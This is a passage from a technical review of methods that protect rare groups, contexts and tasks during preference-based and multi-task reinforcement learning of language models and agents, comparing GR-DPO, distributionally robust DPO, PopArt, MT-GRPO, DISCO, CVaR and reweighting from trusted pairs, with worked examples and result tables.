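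The method does worse when the worst-off group is rare. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the minority did roughly as well as the majority only when the minority share reached about 20%. A separate reward model learns only from its own group's pairs, so a group with 1% of the data has about ten times the error it would have if all the data came from that group. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way of combining preferences that takes less compute, adds that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

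GR-DPO protects groups when the assistant learns from preference pairs, while MaxMin-RLHF protects them when it learns from rewards. Ramesh and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same loss if the prompt names the group, because the assistant can then give each group its own answers. In MaxMin-RLHF, the assistant doesn't know the group, so it has to give everyone the same answer.

MaxMin-RLHF must compare rewards across groups, but preference pairs alone don't allow this because they don't determine the overall level of a group's scores. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the form of the reward function. Developers could also compare how much each group's reward has risen since the start of training, which doesn't depend on that level.

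Even when rewards are comparable across groups, the group with the lowest reward isn't necessarily the most neglected. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the lowest-reward group is the one whose preferences are spread most evenly over the possible responses. A group with only mild preferences could therefore count as the worst off. GR-DPO has a related weakness because, like group DRO, it can give noisy groups too much weight.

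### Protection without named groups

Other methods prepare the model for any dataset sufficiently similar to the training data, without using groups. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise the highest loss over all distributions within a distance ρ of the training data. Their two versions measure distance differently.

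KLDPO uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can change how common each training example is but can't add new ones. In practice, each pair gets a weight proportional to e^(loss/τ). At τ = 0.1, a pair whose loss is 0.3 higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples have to move to turn one dataset into another, so it also covers examples slightly different from those in training. Xu and colleagues approximate WDPO with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the input changes. Neither method can help much with a context that is missing from the training data and very different from it.

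In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually changed the test preferences to reward anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences resembled the training data but got much worse as they changed, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable.

They also trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on general benchmarks. One version of KLDPO scored higher than DPO on instruction following (75% versus 62%) and mathematics (22% versus 3%), but lower on multistep reasoning (36% versus 44%). Part of the improvement may come from a weak DPO baseline. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same Llama model with ordinary DPO on different data and reached 75.4% on instruction following and 19.5% on mathematics.

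Early theory suggested that this protection needs far more data. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, halving the error in the parameters takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with four times as many for ordinary DPO. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, later proved that four times as many is also enough for WDPO and KLDPO, so the higher figure was a limitation of the earlier proof. Their own method, which uses regression to learn the difference in reward between two responses, did better than earlier methods on preference mixtures absent from training.

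Jian and Yang's method, TPO, combines protection against changes in the groups' shares, the prompts and the preference labels. They also tested each protection separately. The version that only reweights groups includes GR-DPO as a special case, so the tests directly compare named groups with group-free protection. The table gives worst-group accuracy for two small models.

| Model and test data | DPO | WDPO | Group weights only |
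|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same mixture as training | 77.8% | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| Qwen, different group shares | 76.2% | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, all three changes | 76.4% | 78.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama, same mixture as training | 86.2% | 84.2% | 87.0% |
| Llama, different group shares | 83.4% | 80.9% | 83.4% |
| Llama, all three changes | 82.6% | 81.2% | 82.9% |

One further test changed only the prompts, and another changed only the preferences. Across all five tests, WDPO beat DPO every time with Qwen but lost four times with Llama. Group weights alone changed worst-group accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.3 points, with average gains of 0.4 points for Qwen and 0.3 for Llama.

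The full TPO method reached 85.1%, 81.7% and 79.9% in the three Qwen tests in the table. Protection against changed prompts came close on its own, at 83.8%, 80.4% and 79.7%. The six groups came from automatic clustering of the texts, so what made a response better may not have differed much between them. Ramesh and colleagues expect little benefit from group weights when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

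### When protection is too cautious

Protecting a model against every nearby distribution means protecting it against some that are very unlikely. Suppose 95 of 100 judges prefer response A to response B. Ordinary training gives A a probability of 95%. KLDPO gives the five dissenting labels more weight because their loss is higher, which lowers the probability to 81% if τ is 1 and to 57% if τ is 0.1. The model still ranks A first, but with much less confidence, even though nearly all the judges agree. The method can't distinguish mistaken labels from those that come from a neglected group.

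One response, used in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), is to protect only against uncertainty about the preferences, on the grounds that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses but not about what people want. This reasoning is less convincing for a rare context such as Polish in the Nvidia data, where the 180 pairs are also a small sample of the prompts. In Jian and Yang's experiments with Qwen, protecting against changed prompts raised worst-group accuracy more than protecting against changed preferences in all five tests.

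Another response is to minimise the largest regret an assistant could have, where regret is the gap between its reward and the best reward available if the true scores were known. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) take this approach in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for an assistant whose reward model may be wrong. The usual robust method instead maximises the lowest reward the assistant could receive.

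Suppose a reward model scores two responses 1 and 0, and its errors could add up to 2 points. The table compares three ways of answering.

| How often the assistant gives the higher-scoring response | Lowest possible average reward | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always | −1 | 1 |
| 75% of the time | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% of the time | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Maximising the lowest reward leads to choosing between the two responses by coin toss, which ignores the reward model. Minimising regret leads to giving the higher-scoring response 75% of the time.

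Wang and colleagues trained a small language model with both methods and scored it with a separate reward model. The best average improvement was 0.79 with the usual robust method and 1.43 with the regret method. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, reached 1.27 without protection. A simpler version of the regret method reached 1.17, so the choice of goal doesn't explain the whole result. The experiment concerned errors in the reward model and had no groups, but the usual robust method did worse than no protection.

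### Is the worst-off group the right target?

If groups disagree and the assistant has to treat them alike, developers must choose which groups to disappoint. In this invented example, 90% of users belong to group 1, and satisfaction runs from 0 to 100 on a scale comparable between groups.

| Assistant | Group 1 (90%) | Group 2 (10%) | Average | Lowest | Largest shortfall from a group's best score |
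|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 74.0 | 20 | 32 |
| B | 76 | 50 | 73.4 | 50 | 4 |
| C | 55 | 52 | 54.7 | 52 | 25 |

The average favours A, while max-min, which maximises the lowest score, favours C.

The argument for averaging is that it counts every user equally. Moving from B to C takes 21 points from each of 90 people to give 2 points to each of 10. C still ranks higher under max-min, and would even if group 2 had only one member. An average can also protect a minority if it measures how much people gain or lose. In the Pell Grant example, averaging outcomes instead of counting preferences would have favoured mentioning the grant.

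A group may supply 10% of the preference data because of how a company recruited its annotators, which is a poor reason to give its members less influence. Max-min avoids this by ignoring each group's share of the data. Chakraborty and colleagues base it on an egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which holds that society should maximise the welfare of whoever is worst off. Maximising the average can also let the same people lose on every question. In the example, it means choosing A over B to raise the average by 0.6 points, although this leaves group 2 with a score of 20 instead of 50.

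B is the best choice under two compromise objectives. An equal mixture of the average and the lowest score, like Ramesh and colleagues' objective with χ = 0.5, gives 47 for A, 61.7 for B and 53.4 for C. Minimising the largest shortfall from each group's best score also favours B. Jian and Yang's method limits how far the group weights can move from the groups' shares in the data. With a limit of 10 percentage points, a group with a 2% share could receive at most 12% of the weight. This prevents a tiny group from dominating training, but someone still has to choose the limit, as with χ.

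These goals conflict less if the assistant has information about the user. Developers can include the user's group in the prompt, as GR-DPO does, or predict each user's preferences separately, as the personalised methods tested in *PAFO* do. But a group can contain its own minorities. The experiment with five countries always treated the most popular answer in Japan as the right one for Japan, so a Japanese user who disagreed with the majority would still have been neglected.

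## Are some tasks neglected when one agent is trained by reinforcement on many?

An agent that learns many tasks by reinforcement can neglect some of them even if every task supplies the same amount of data. Tasks with large rewards can dominate training, and a task the agent always fails may give it nothing to learn from. Several remedies work well in games and on problems with checkable answers. But most of the experiments gave every task an equal share of the data, so they are better evidence about hard tasks than about rare ones.

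### Tasks with large returns

A value function is usually trained to minimise the squared error between its prediction and the return, the total reward the agent goes on to receive. Updates to both the value function and the agent's behaviour are therefore proportional to the gap between prediction and return. If one game awards thousands of points and another awards ten, the first produces much larger updates, and the network learns mostly from it.

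In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one agent on 57 Atari games. The average return rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never exceeded 15 in Bowling. At the same relative error, updates from Crazy Climber would be more than 160 times as large as those from Bowling.

Developers often dealt with this by capping the size of each reward. Capping changes the goal, because an agent with capped positive rewards learns to collect rewards often instead of collecting the most points. Returns still differ between games, because they also depend on how often rewards come and how well the agent plays.

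PopArt rescales the returns instead. It tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns in each task. The network predicts a normalised value n, and the prediction in points is

value = σn + μ

Training compares n with (return − μ)/σ, so the errors are of similar size in every task. But μ and σ change as the agent improves, and each change would shift the network's existing predictions. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer, which computes n from weights w and a constant b. When the statistics change from μ and σ to μ′ and σ′, the new settings are

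w′ = (σ/σ′)w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

Suppose μ is 50, σ is 10 and n is 2, so the predicted value is 70. If μ rises to 100 and σ to 20, the adjusted layer gives n = −1.5. The prediction is then 20 × (−1.5) + 100, which is still 70.

Each task has its own statistics and its own output in the value function. The part of the network that chooses actions doesn't receive the task's label, so the agent doesn't need the label after training.

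In the table below, 0% is the score of an agent that acts at random and 100% is the score of a human player. The Atari figures are medians over the games. The figures for DeepMind Lab, a set of tasks in a 3D world, are means over the tasks, with each task's score capped at 100%.

| Tasks | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, capped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| 57 Atari games, original rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |
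| 30 DeepMind Lab tasks | 60.6% | 73.5% |

With the original rewards and no PopArt, the agent learned nothing in at least half of the games. A version with a separate output for each game but no rescaling did slightly worse than the ordinary agent, so the improvement came from the rescaling. But medians don't show how the agent did in its worst games.

PopArt corrects the scale of a task's returns but doesn't change how often the task appears, so a task with 2% of the data still supplies only about 2% of the updates. PopArt can even reduce a rare task's influence. If that task's returns were 100 times as large as every other task's, its updates would outweigh all the others combined by about two to one before rescaling. After rescaling, the others would outweigh it by 49 to one.

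### One prediction for different environments

A value function can also neglect a task because it has no information about which task the agent is doing. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, studied this problem in agents trained on many versions of one environment. (The actor chooses actions, and the critic is the value function.) If the value function receives the same inputs in two versions, training on squared error leads it to predict their average return, weighted by how often each version occurs.

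In one of their examples, half of the attempts take place in an easy environment and half in a hard one, and the same action is better in both. Once the agent nearly always chooses that action, the shared value function predicts 0.6, the average of 1.0 and 0.2.

| Environment and action | Return | Advantage, shared prediction | Advantage, separate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, better action | 1.0 | +0.4 | 0 |
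| Easy, worse action | 0.9 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Hard, better action | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Hard, worse action | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

With the shared prediction, training encourages the worse action in the easy environment and discourages the better one in the hard environment. These errors cancel on average, because the better action always has a higher advantage than the worse one in the same environment. Liu and colleagues prove that, in simple problems of this kind, the agent eventually learns the best action with either type of prediction. But it learns from individual attempts, and with the shared prediction many of its steps go in the wrong direction, so after limited training it can perform much worse than with the other type.

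The error is larger in environments that supply a smaller share of the attempts, as in the earlier example of a value function with one prediction for all tasks. If the hard environment supplied 2% of the attempts, the shared prediction would be too high by 0.784 there, up from 0.4, but the mean squared error due to sharing would fall from 0.16 to about 0.013.

The remedy is to give the environment's label to the value function but not to the part of the agent that chooses actions. For a simulated two-legged robot trained on 100 terrains, this raised the return on new terrains from 90.7 to 155.6 with one design and to 190.4 with another that had a separate output for each terrain. Without the label, making the value function about five times as large did not help. In a control experiment with two identical environments, the label made no difference.

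Liu and colleagues also tested separate outputs on 16 video games, each with 200 training levels. On new levels, the return rose in 14 of the 16 games, and the average increase was 40.8%. With PopArt added, the average increase was only 33.3%. Levels of the same game presumably have similar reward scales, so there was less for PopArt to correct.

A separate output for a rare environment has little data to learn from, like a separate reward model for a small group. Sharing the network's earlier layers helps. On the robot task, a completely separate value function for each terrain learned much more slowly than the versions that shared these layers.

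Large shared value functions can even do better than specialists. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, trained agents on more than 280 simulated control tasks and games. They used a much larger value function, gave it a learned code for each task, and normalised the rewards. They also changed the loss so that the value function predicted probabilities for ranges of return instead of a single number, which makes update sizes less sensitive to the size of the returns.

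In experiments by Nauman and colleagues, agents trained on many tasks matched or outperformed agents trained on one. The larger network accounted for more than 60% of the improvement, and the tasks' gradients conflicted less often as the network grew. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that larger networks benefited more from training one value function on several definitions of reward. Nauman and colleagues' agent practised all tasks in parallel, so their results don't show how a large value function would treat a task that made up 2% of the training.

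### How success on one task can delay another

An agent generates its own training data, so it rarely sees examples of success on a task it usually fails. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) showed how this can make an agent learn tasks one after another even when it practises all of them at once.

Their simplest case has two tasks with two possible actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in the first task and nothing in the second, while action 2 does the opposite. The agent has one parameter for each task and a third that makes action 1 more likely in both, so the tasks pull the third parameter in opposite directions. Let J₁ and J₂ be the success rates, and let u = J(1 − J) for each task. With small training steps, the success rates change at these speeds:

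speed of J₁ = 2u₁² − u₁u₂

speed of J₂ = 2u₂² − u₁u₂

The first term comes from the task's own data and the second from interference by the other task. The value of u is small when the agent almost always fails, because it gets few rewards, and when it almost always succeeds, because it has little left to learn.

Suppose the agent succeeds 50% of the time at the first task and 10% of the time at the second. Then u₁ is 0.25 and u₂ is 0.09, so the first success rate rises at a speed of 0.103 while the second falls at a speed of 0.006. The interference fades once the agent has nearly mastered the first task, but by then the agent may hardly ever succeed at the second. At success rates of 99% and 1%, overall progress is more than 600 times slower than when both rates are 50%, so the learning curve is almost flat until the agent improves at the second task.

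Supervised learning on the same two tasks has no such plateaus. The training data always include the right action, so the task with the lower success rate provides the stronger signal. At success rates of 50% and 10%, the second task would improve at a speed of 0.117, even though the tasks still conflict over the third parameter.

These equations give the tasks equal shares. With shares of 98% and 2%, the second task's speed becomes 2 × 0.02 × u₂² − 0.98 × u₁u₂. Even if the agent starts with a success rate of 50% at both tasks, it gets worse at the rare one until its success rate at the common one reaches about 99%.

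In simulations with two tasks, about 20% of runs hit an extremely flat plateau. With eight tasks, agents often learned the last few one at a time, and each plateau lasted much longer than the one before. The problem disappeared when each task had its own network or when the agent gathered data by acting at random. Schaul and colleagues point out that many larger systems show no visible plateaus, possibly because they use techniques that reduce interference. Averaging learning curves over several runs can also hide plateaus, so detecting them requires looking at each task in each run.

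### Prompts that produce no gradient

GRPO, now a common method for training language models to reason, has no value function. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the advantage of each answer is

advantage = (reward − mean reward for the prompt) / standard deviation of the rewards for the prompt

Each prompt therefore has its own baseline and scale, so one task's average reward can't distort another task's advantages. But if all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on training.

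If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p and writes G answers, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. The table gives the share of prompts that remain useful, assuming a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

| Chance of a correct answer | Useful prompts, 8 answers each | Useful prompts, 72 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 5% | 34% | 98% |
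| 1% | 8% | 52% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose half the prompts in a batch come from a task with a 50% success rate and half from a task with a 1% success rate. With eight answers per prompt, the harder task supplies only 7% of the useful prompts. It would need about 13 times as many prompts as the easier one to supply half of them. Prompts that the model always answers correctly also drop out, but this does less harm.

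Tasks can have unequal influence even when their prompts are useful. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, sampled several tasks equally often and measured the squared length of each task's gradient under GRPO. In one mixture, it was up to 15 times as large for programming as for mathematics, although programming improved less than most of the other tasks. In another, it was up to 33 times as large for simple arithmetic as for harder mathematics, but arithmetic improved least in the second half of training.

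They then sampled tasks with large gradients more often, to test whether those tasks had more to gain. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. Rewards, advantages and text length didn't explain the differences in gradient size. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards therefore doesn't give tasks equal influence.

### Multi-Task GRPO

An obvious response is to give the weakest task more weight, as group DRO does. Ramesh, who earlier led the work on GR-DPO, adapted this idea to reinforcement learning in *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026). The method, MT-GRPO, has to solve three problems.

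The first is that GRPO's loss doesn't measure how well the model is doing, so it can't determine the task weights the way losses do in group DRO. The loss is built from advantages, which are zero both when all answers are wrong and when all are right. A task that the model can't do at all may therefore have the same loss as one it has mastered. MT-GRPO uses each task's average reward instead.

The second problem is that training strictly for the task with the lowest reward can reduce training to one task at a time. In a test with three tasks, nearly all the weight went to whichever task was worst, then shifted when a different task became the worst. One task received almost no weight for most of the training.

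MT-GRPO therefore also considers how much each task is improving. It calculates a signal for every task:

signal = improvement + λ × average reward

Improvement is the change in the task's GRPO objective after an update. Developers choose λ. A task gains weight if its signal is below the weighted average and loses weight otherwise. The table shows an invented example with three tasks that start with equal weights.

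| Task | Average reward | Improvement | Signal, λ = 0.2 | Signal, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Average | | | 0.13 | 0.63 |

At λ = 0.2, only C gains weight, because B is already improving. At λ = 1.2, both B and C gain weight, and B gains the most because its reward is lowest.

The third problem is that zero-gradient prompts distort the weights. In one run with adaptive weights, a task called ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but supplied only about 45% of the useful prompts. MT-GRPO corrects this with a sampler that works as follows:

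1. Use the task weights to decide how many useful prompts the batch should contain from each task.
2. Generate answers to about three times as many prompts as the batch needs, drawing more from tasks whose prompts often produce no gradient.
3. Discard the prompts that produce no gradient.
4. Draw more prompts for tasks that are still short, up to a fixed number of rounds.

If 75% of a task's prompts usually produce no gradient, step 2 multiplies the task's weight by four. The multiplier can't exceed five, so tasks where more than 80% of prompts produce no gradient depend more on the extra rounds. If the model never solves a task, extra prompts won't help unless some wrong answers earn partial credit.

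### Results and costs of MT-GRPO

Ramesh and colleagues first trained a three-billion-parameter model on three kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, the model must find a calculation that reaches a target number. Zebra is a logic puzzle, and in ARC the model must infer a rule from examples. They compared MT-GRPO with ordinary GRPO and with DAPO, a variant that also replaces zero-gradient prompts but doesn't control which tasks the replacements come from.

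| Method | Accuracy on the worst task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with the sampler and equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |
| MT-GRPO, λ = 0.25 | 58.8% | above DAPO |

MT-GRPO outperformed GRPO by 28 points, but DAPO achieved about 22 of those points without adaptive task weights. Using the weights without the sampler lowered average accuracy by eight points. The differences among the last three methods are less certain because each task had only 200 test questions, so a score near 55% has a margin of error of about seven points.

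Each MT-GRPO training step took about 10% longer than a DAPO step because the model had to answer more prompts. But with λ = 0.2, MT-GRPO reached 50% accuracy on its worst task after 38.6 hours, compared with 98 hours for DAPO.

The second experiment used nine tasks: easy, medium and hard versions of each puzzle. The researchers tried four values of λ from 0.1 to 1.2. Higher values improved accuracy on the worst task but lowered average accuracy. At λ = 1.2, accuracy on the worst task was 46.3%, about 16 points higher than with GRPO and six points higher than with DAPO. With λ at 0.1 or 0.3, the model did better than DAPO on the hard versions and worse on the easy ones. At higher values, the gains were concentrated on the hard Zebra puzzles, the worst task.

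A model trained on the three kinds of puzzle one after another scored at most 41.1% on its worst task. The result depended on the order of training, and the model got worse at earlier puzzles when it moved on to later ones.

A seven-billion-parameter model was then trained on mathematics, ARC, and questions about chemistry and physics. Accuracy on ARC, the worst task, was 15.0% with GRPO and 25.0% with DAPO. MT-GRPO reached 33.1% with λ = 0.05 and 37.6% with λ = 0.2, but average accuracy was again lower with λ = 0.2.

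A simpler way to stop the weights collapsing onto one task is to pull them towards equal values. Compared with the improvement signal, this gave similar accuracy on the worst task, higher average accuracy and lower accuracy on ARC in the three-task experiment. With nine tasks, the improvement signal did better on the worst task, so the case for using it is stronger when there are many tasks.

The improvement signal also doesn't show whether a task can still improve. If the model is already doing as well as it can on a very hard task, the task's reward is low and its improvement is zero, so the task keeps receiving weight. Group DRO has the same weakness with noisy groups.

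MT-GRPO also needs rewards that are comparable across tasks. All of these experiments used problems with checkable answers, and Ramesh and colleagues leave other kinds of task as an open question. A reward model's scores may not be comparable between prompts, for instance between Polish answers and Python code. If the reward model gave bad Polish answers high scores, MT-GRPO would also give Polish less weight.

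### Weighting by frequency

None of these MT-GRPO experiments made a task rare, but *DISCO Balances the Scales* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did, by varying how 4,000 training prompts were divided among four domains. In one setting, each domain had 25% of the prompts. In the others, one domain had 75% and the remaining three had about 8.3% each. The table shows the accuracy of a half-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO. The last column averages the three runs in which the domain was rare.

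| Test | 75% share | 25% share | 8.3% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 59.0% | 57.9% | 56.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 24.4% | 23.8% | 23.1% |
| Factual questions | 16.6% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 48.3% | 47.4% | 46.2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 90.9% | 89.6% | 88.7% |

Accuracy fell on every test as the domain became rarer, but only by one to three points in total. Because the total number of prompts was fixed, a smaller share also meant fewer examples from that domain, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

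DISCO multiplies the rewards in each domain by a weight that depends on its share p. The simplest version uses the inverse, 1/p, which gives a domain with an 8.3% share nine times the weight of one with a 75% share. The version that worked best was milder:

weight = log(1 + 1/p)

DISCO gives the rare domain only about three times the weight of the common one, so the common domain's influence falls from 75% to about 50%. Inverse weights would reduce it to 25%. DISCO also gives more weight to prompts the model answers correctly less often. It leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because that would cancel the weights.

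Unlike MT-GRPO, DISCO sets its domain weights from the data alone, so a rare domain gets extra weight even if the model already does well there. DISCO also does not fix zero-gradient prompts, because multiplying equal rewards by a weight leaves them equal.

Zhou and colleagues tested six models, averaging accuracy over the five tests and the four uneven mixtures. DISCO scored 0.3 to 4.4 points higher than GRPO for five models and 0.1 points lower for the sixth. The largest improvement was for Qwen3-0.6B. When factual questions made up 75% of the mixture, DISCO raised its accuracy from 57.9% to 82.6% on film reviews, from 22.3% to 35.7% on competition mathematics, and slightly on the factual questions. When mathematics was the common domain, however, DISCO lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 58.9% to 55.2%.

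The domain weights were not enough by themselves. Without the difficulty weights, they changed three models' average accuracy by −0.3, 0.0 and +0.7 points compared with GRPO. With both kinds of weight, the changes were +1.6, −0.1 and +1.7 points.

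## What can be done when rare contexts are unlabelled or almost absent?

Developers can give rare examples more weight without group labels, but on preference data the simplest methods also give more weight to mislabelled pairs and to pairs on which judges disagreed. Learning the weights from a small set of trusted pairs avoids much of this problem, but helps only in the domain those pairs represent. If a context has almost no pairs, developers can collect more, transfer what the reward model has learned in other contexts, or limit how much training relies on the reward model's scores in that context.

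### Training on the highest losses

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but conditional value at risk (CVaR) needs only the losses. At level α, CVaR is the mean loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. With 100,000 pairs and α = 2%, training lowers the mean loss on whichever 2,000 pairs have the highest loss under the current model.

CVaR here is the mean loss on the 2,000 pairs with the highest loss. No context with 2,000 or more pairs can have a higher mean loss than that, so a low CVaR guarantees a low training loss in every such context, including ones nobody has thought of. But the 2,000 worst pairs rarely come from a single context, and much of the training effort therefore goes into a mix of pairs that doesn't match any real context.

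*Just Train Twice* proposes a method with three steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect every training example that this model gets wrong.
3. Train a second model on all the data, repeating the collected examples a fixed number of times.

A model whose training is stopped early has usually learned the shortcut and little else, so its mistakes are concentrated where the shortcut fails. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the four datasets described earlier.

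| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap between average training and group DRO, while CVaR closes about 21% by the same calculation. Just Train Twice still falls 0.6 to 7.8 points short of group DRO, and its accuracy over all examples is 4.2 points lower than with average training.

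Just Train Twice works best when the neglected group is heavily overrepresented among the first model's mistakes. On Waterbirds, the worst group made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the mistakes. On MultiNLI, it made up 1.0% of the data and only 2.2% of the mistakes, and the method closed less than half of the gap.

CVaR does worse partly because it keeps changing which examples it upweights. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the highest-loss examples swung between 1% and 10% during training. Just Train Twice had the same weakness when the researchers updated its list of mistakes during the second round of training. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 passes through the data and 72.1% with one every 20 passes.

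Methods like these still depend on group labels for choosing their settings. Choosing Just Train Twice's settings by average accuracy instead lowered its worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 81.1% to 40.6%. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) describes a method that trains the network on one part of the data and retrains its final layer on another. It compared well with both Just Train Twice and group DRO, but it too needs group labels, at least in the validation set.

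### Dissenting judges look like a neglected group

These tests used images and texts with fairly reliable labels. On preference data, CVaR and Just Train Twice, like KLDPO, can't distinguish a neglected group's examples from dissenting or mistaken votes.

The earlier length example shows how much damage this can do. Judges prefer the longer answer in 80% of the 98,000 common pairs and 20% of the 2,000 rare pairs. A first model that always scores the longer answer higher gets 19,600 common pairs and 1,600 rare pairs wrong. Rare pairs make up 2% of the data and 7.5% of the mistakes, but more than nine in ten mistakes are still on common pairs where the judge preferred the shorter answer.

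Suppose the second model can tell the two contexts apart. It will learn the weighted share of votes in each.

| Weight on the mistakes | Common context: share for the longer answer | Rare context: share for the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 94% |
| 8 | 33% | 97% |

At a weight of 4, the model has no preference in the common context, and at 8 it prefers the wrong response. In general, if a share p of judges prefer one response and the first model also ranks it higher, the weight must stay below p/(1 − p). That limit is 19 where 95% of judges agree but only 1.5 where 60% do, and a single weight has to work for both kinds of pair.

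In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of wrong labels directly. The task was to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They first removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples that ordinary models fitted worst. CVaR training was accurate and stable on the rest. Then they flipped 20% of the labels at random. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, while CVaR training became much less accurate and its results jumped up and down from one pass to the next.

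Their remedy is to ignore the very highest losses in each batch, assuming these come from bad examples, and to train on the highest of the rest. On CelebA, this raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2%, compared with 53.9% for ordinary training. On CivilComments, where ordinary training reached 64.6%, it raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 63.9% to 68.0%, although the margins of error overlap.

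On CelebA, ignoring only about 0.5% of the data worked best. Preference data contain far more dissent than that. In the length example, about 20% of the votes on common pairs are dissenting, and every pair the first model gets wrong has the same loss, whatever its context. Ignoring the 20% of pairs with the highest loss would therefore also discard about 94% of the rare pairs that could correct the model.

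### Weights learned from trusted pairs

A small set of reliable pairs can help to separate a neglected context from bad labels. In October 2026, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used this idea to train reward models. They keep the trusted pairs, called the target set, out of ordinary training and use them to find the best weight for every other pair. The problem has two levels:

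- inner level: train a reward model on the weighted pairs
- outer level: choose weights, none of them negative, that give the trained model the lowest loss on the target set

The outer level depends on a quantity called the metagradient. For each training pair, it is the rate at which the loss on the target set would change if that pair had slightly more weight during training. Computing it means tracing the effect of the weight through the training steps that follow. If more weight on a pair would lower the target loss, the pair's weight goes up, and otherwise it goes down:

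new weight = old weight − step size × metagradient, or zero if the result is negative

All weights start at 1. Calculating the metagradient through a full training run for every update would take a lot of compute, so Driss and colleagues usually divide each run into ten segments and update the weights after each one. Looking ahead by one training step takes much less compute but worked worse.

The main training set contained 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. One target set, STEM, had 6,796 pairs on mathematics, science and code, labelled by qualified annotators or by checking the answers. Another 6,796 pairs served as a test. A half-billion-parameter model trained with learned weights on the comparisons had a 15% lower test loss than the same model trained without them. Its loss was 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that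 only discards unhelpful pairs.

These losses are still high. A model that scores all responses equally has a loss of 0.693, and in one of the paper's comparisons the unweighted model's loss was only slightly lower, at 0.663. The learned weights lowered it to 0.557, which raises the typical probability of the correct choice from about 52% to 57%.

The method also needs a lot of trusted data by the standards of a rare context. The STEM target set was nearly 38 times as large as the set of Polish pairs in the Nvidia data. But not all of the STEM pairs have to guide the weights. Driss and colleagues got a lower test loss by using 250 of them as the target and adding the rest to the training data than by using them all for either purpose alone. This held for every data budget they tried, down to the smallest of about 1,700 pairs.

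The weights can overfit when there are few trusted pairs and every training pair has its own weight. The paper's other target set, Expert, had 3,000 pairs with sophisticated, specialised prompts. On the full training set, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones lowered only the target loss. Predicting each weight from the pair's text reduces the number of parameters to 4,609, regardless of the dataset's size. This worked about as well as separate weights, and the same predictor also helped with new training pairs and with models of up to seven billion parameters.

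Unlike Just Train Twice, the method can give less weight to bad labels. Driss and colleagues mixed in 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. The weights on these pairs fell during training, and in almost all the mixtures the model regained the performance it had lost because of the bad data.

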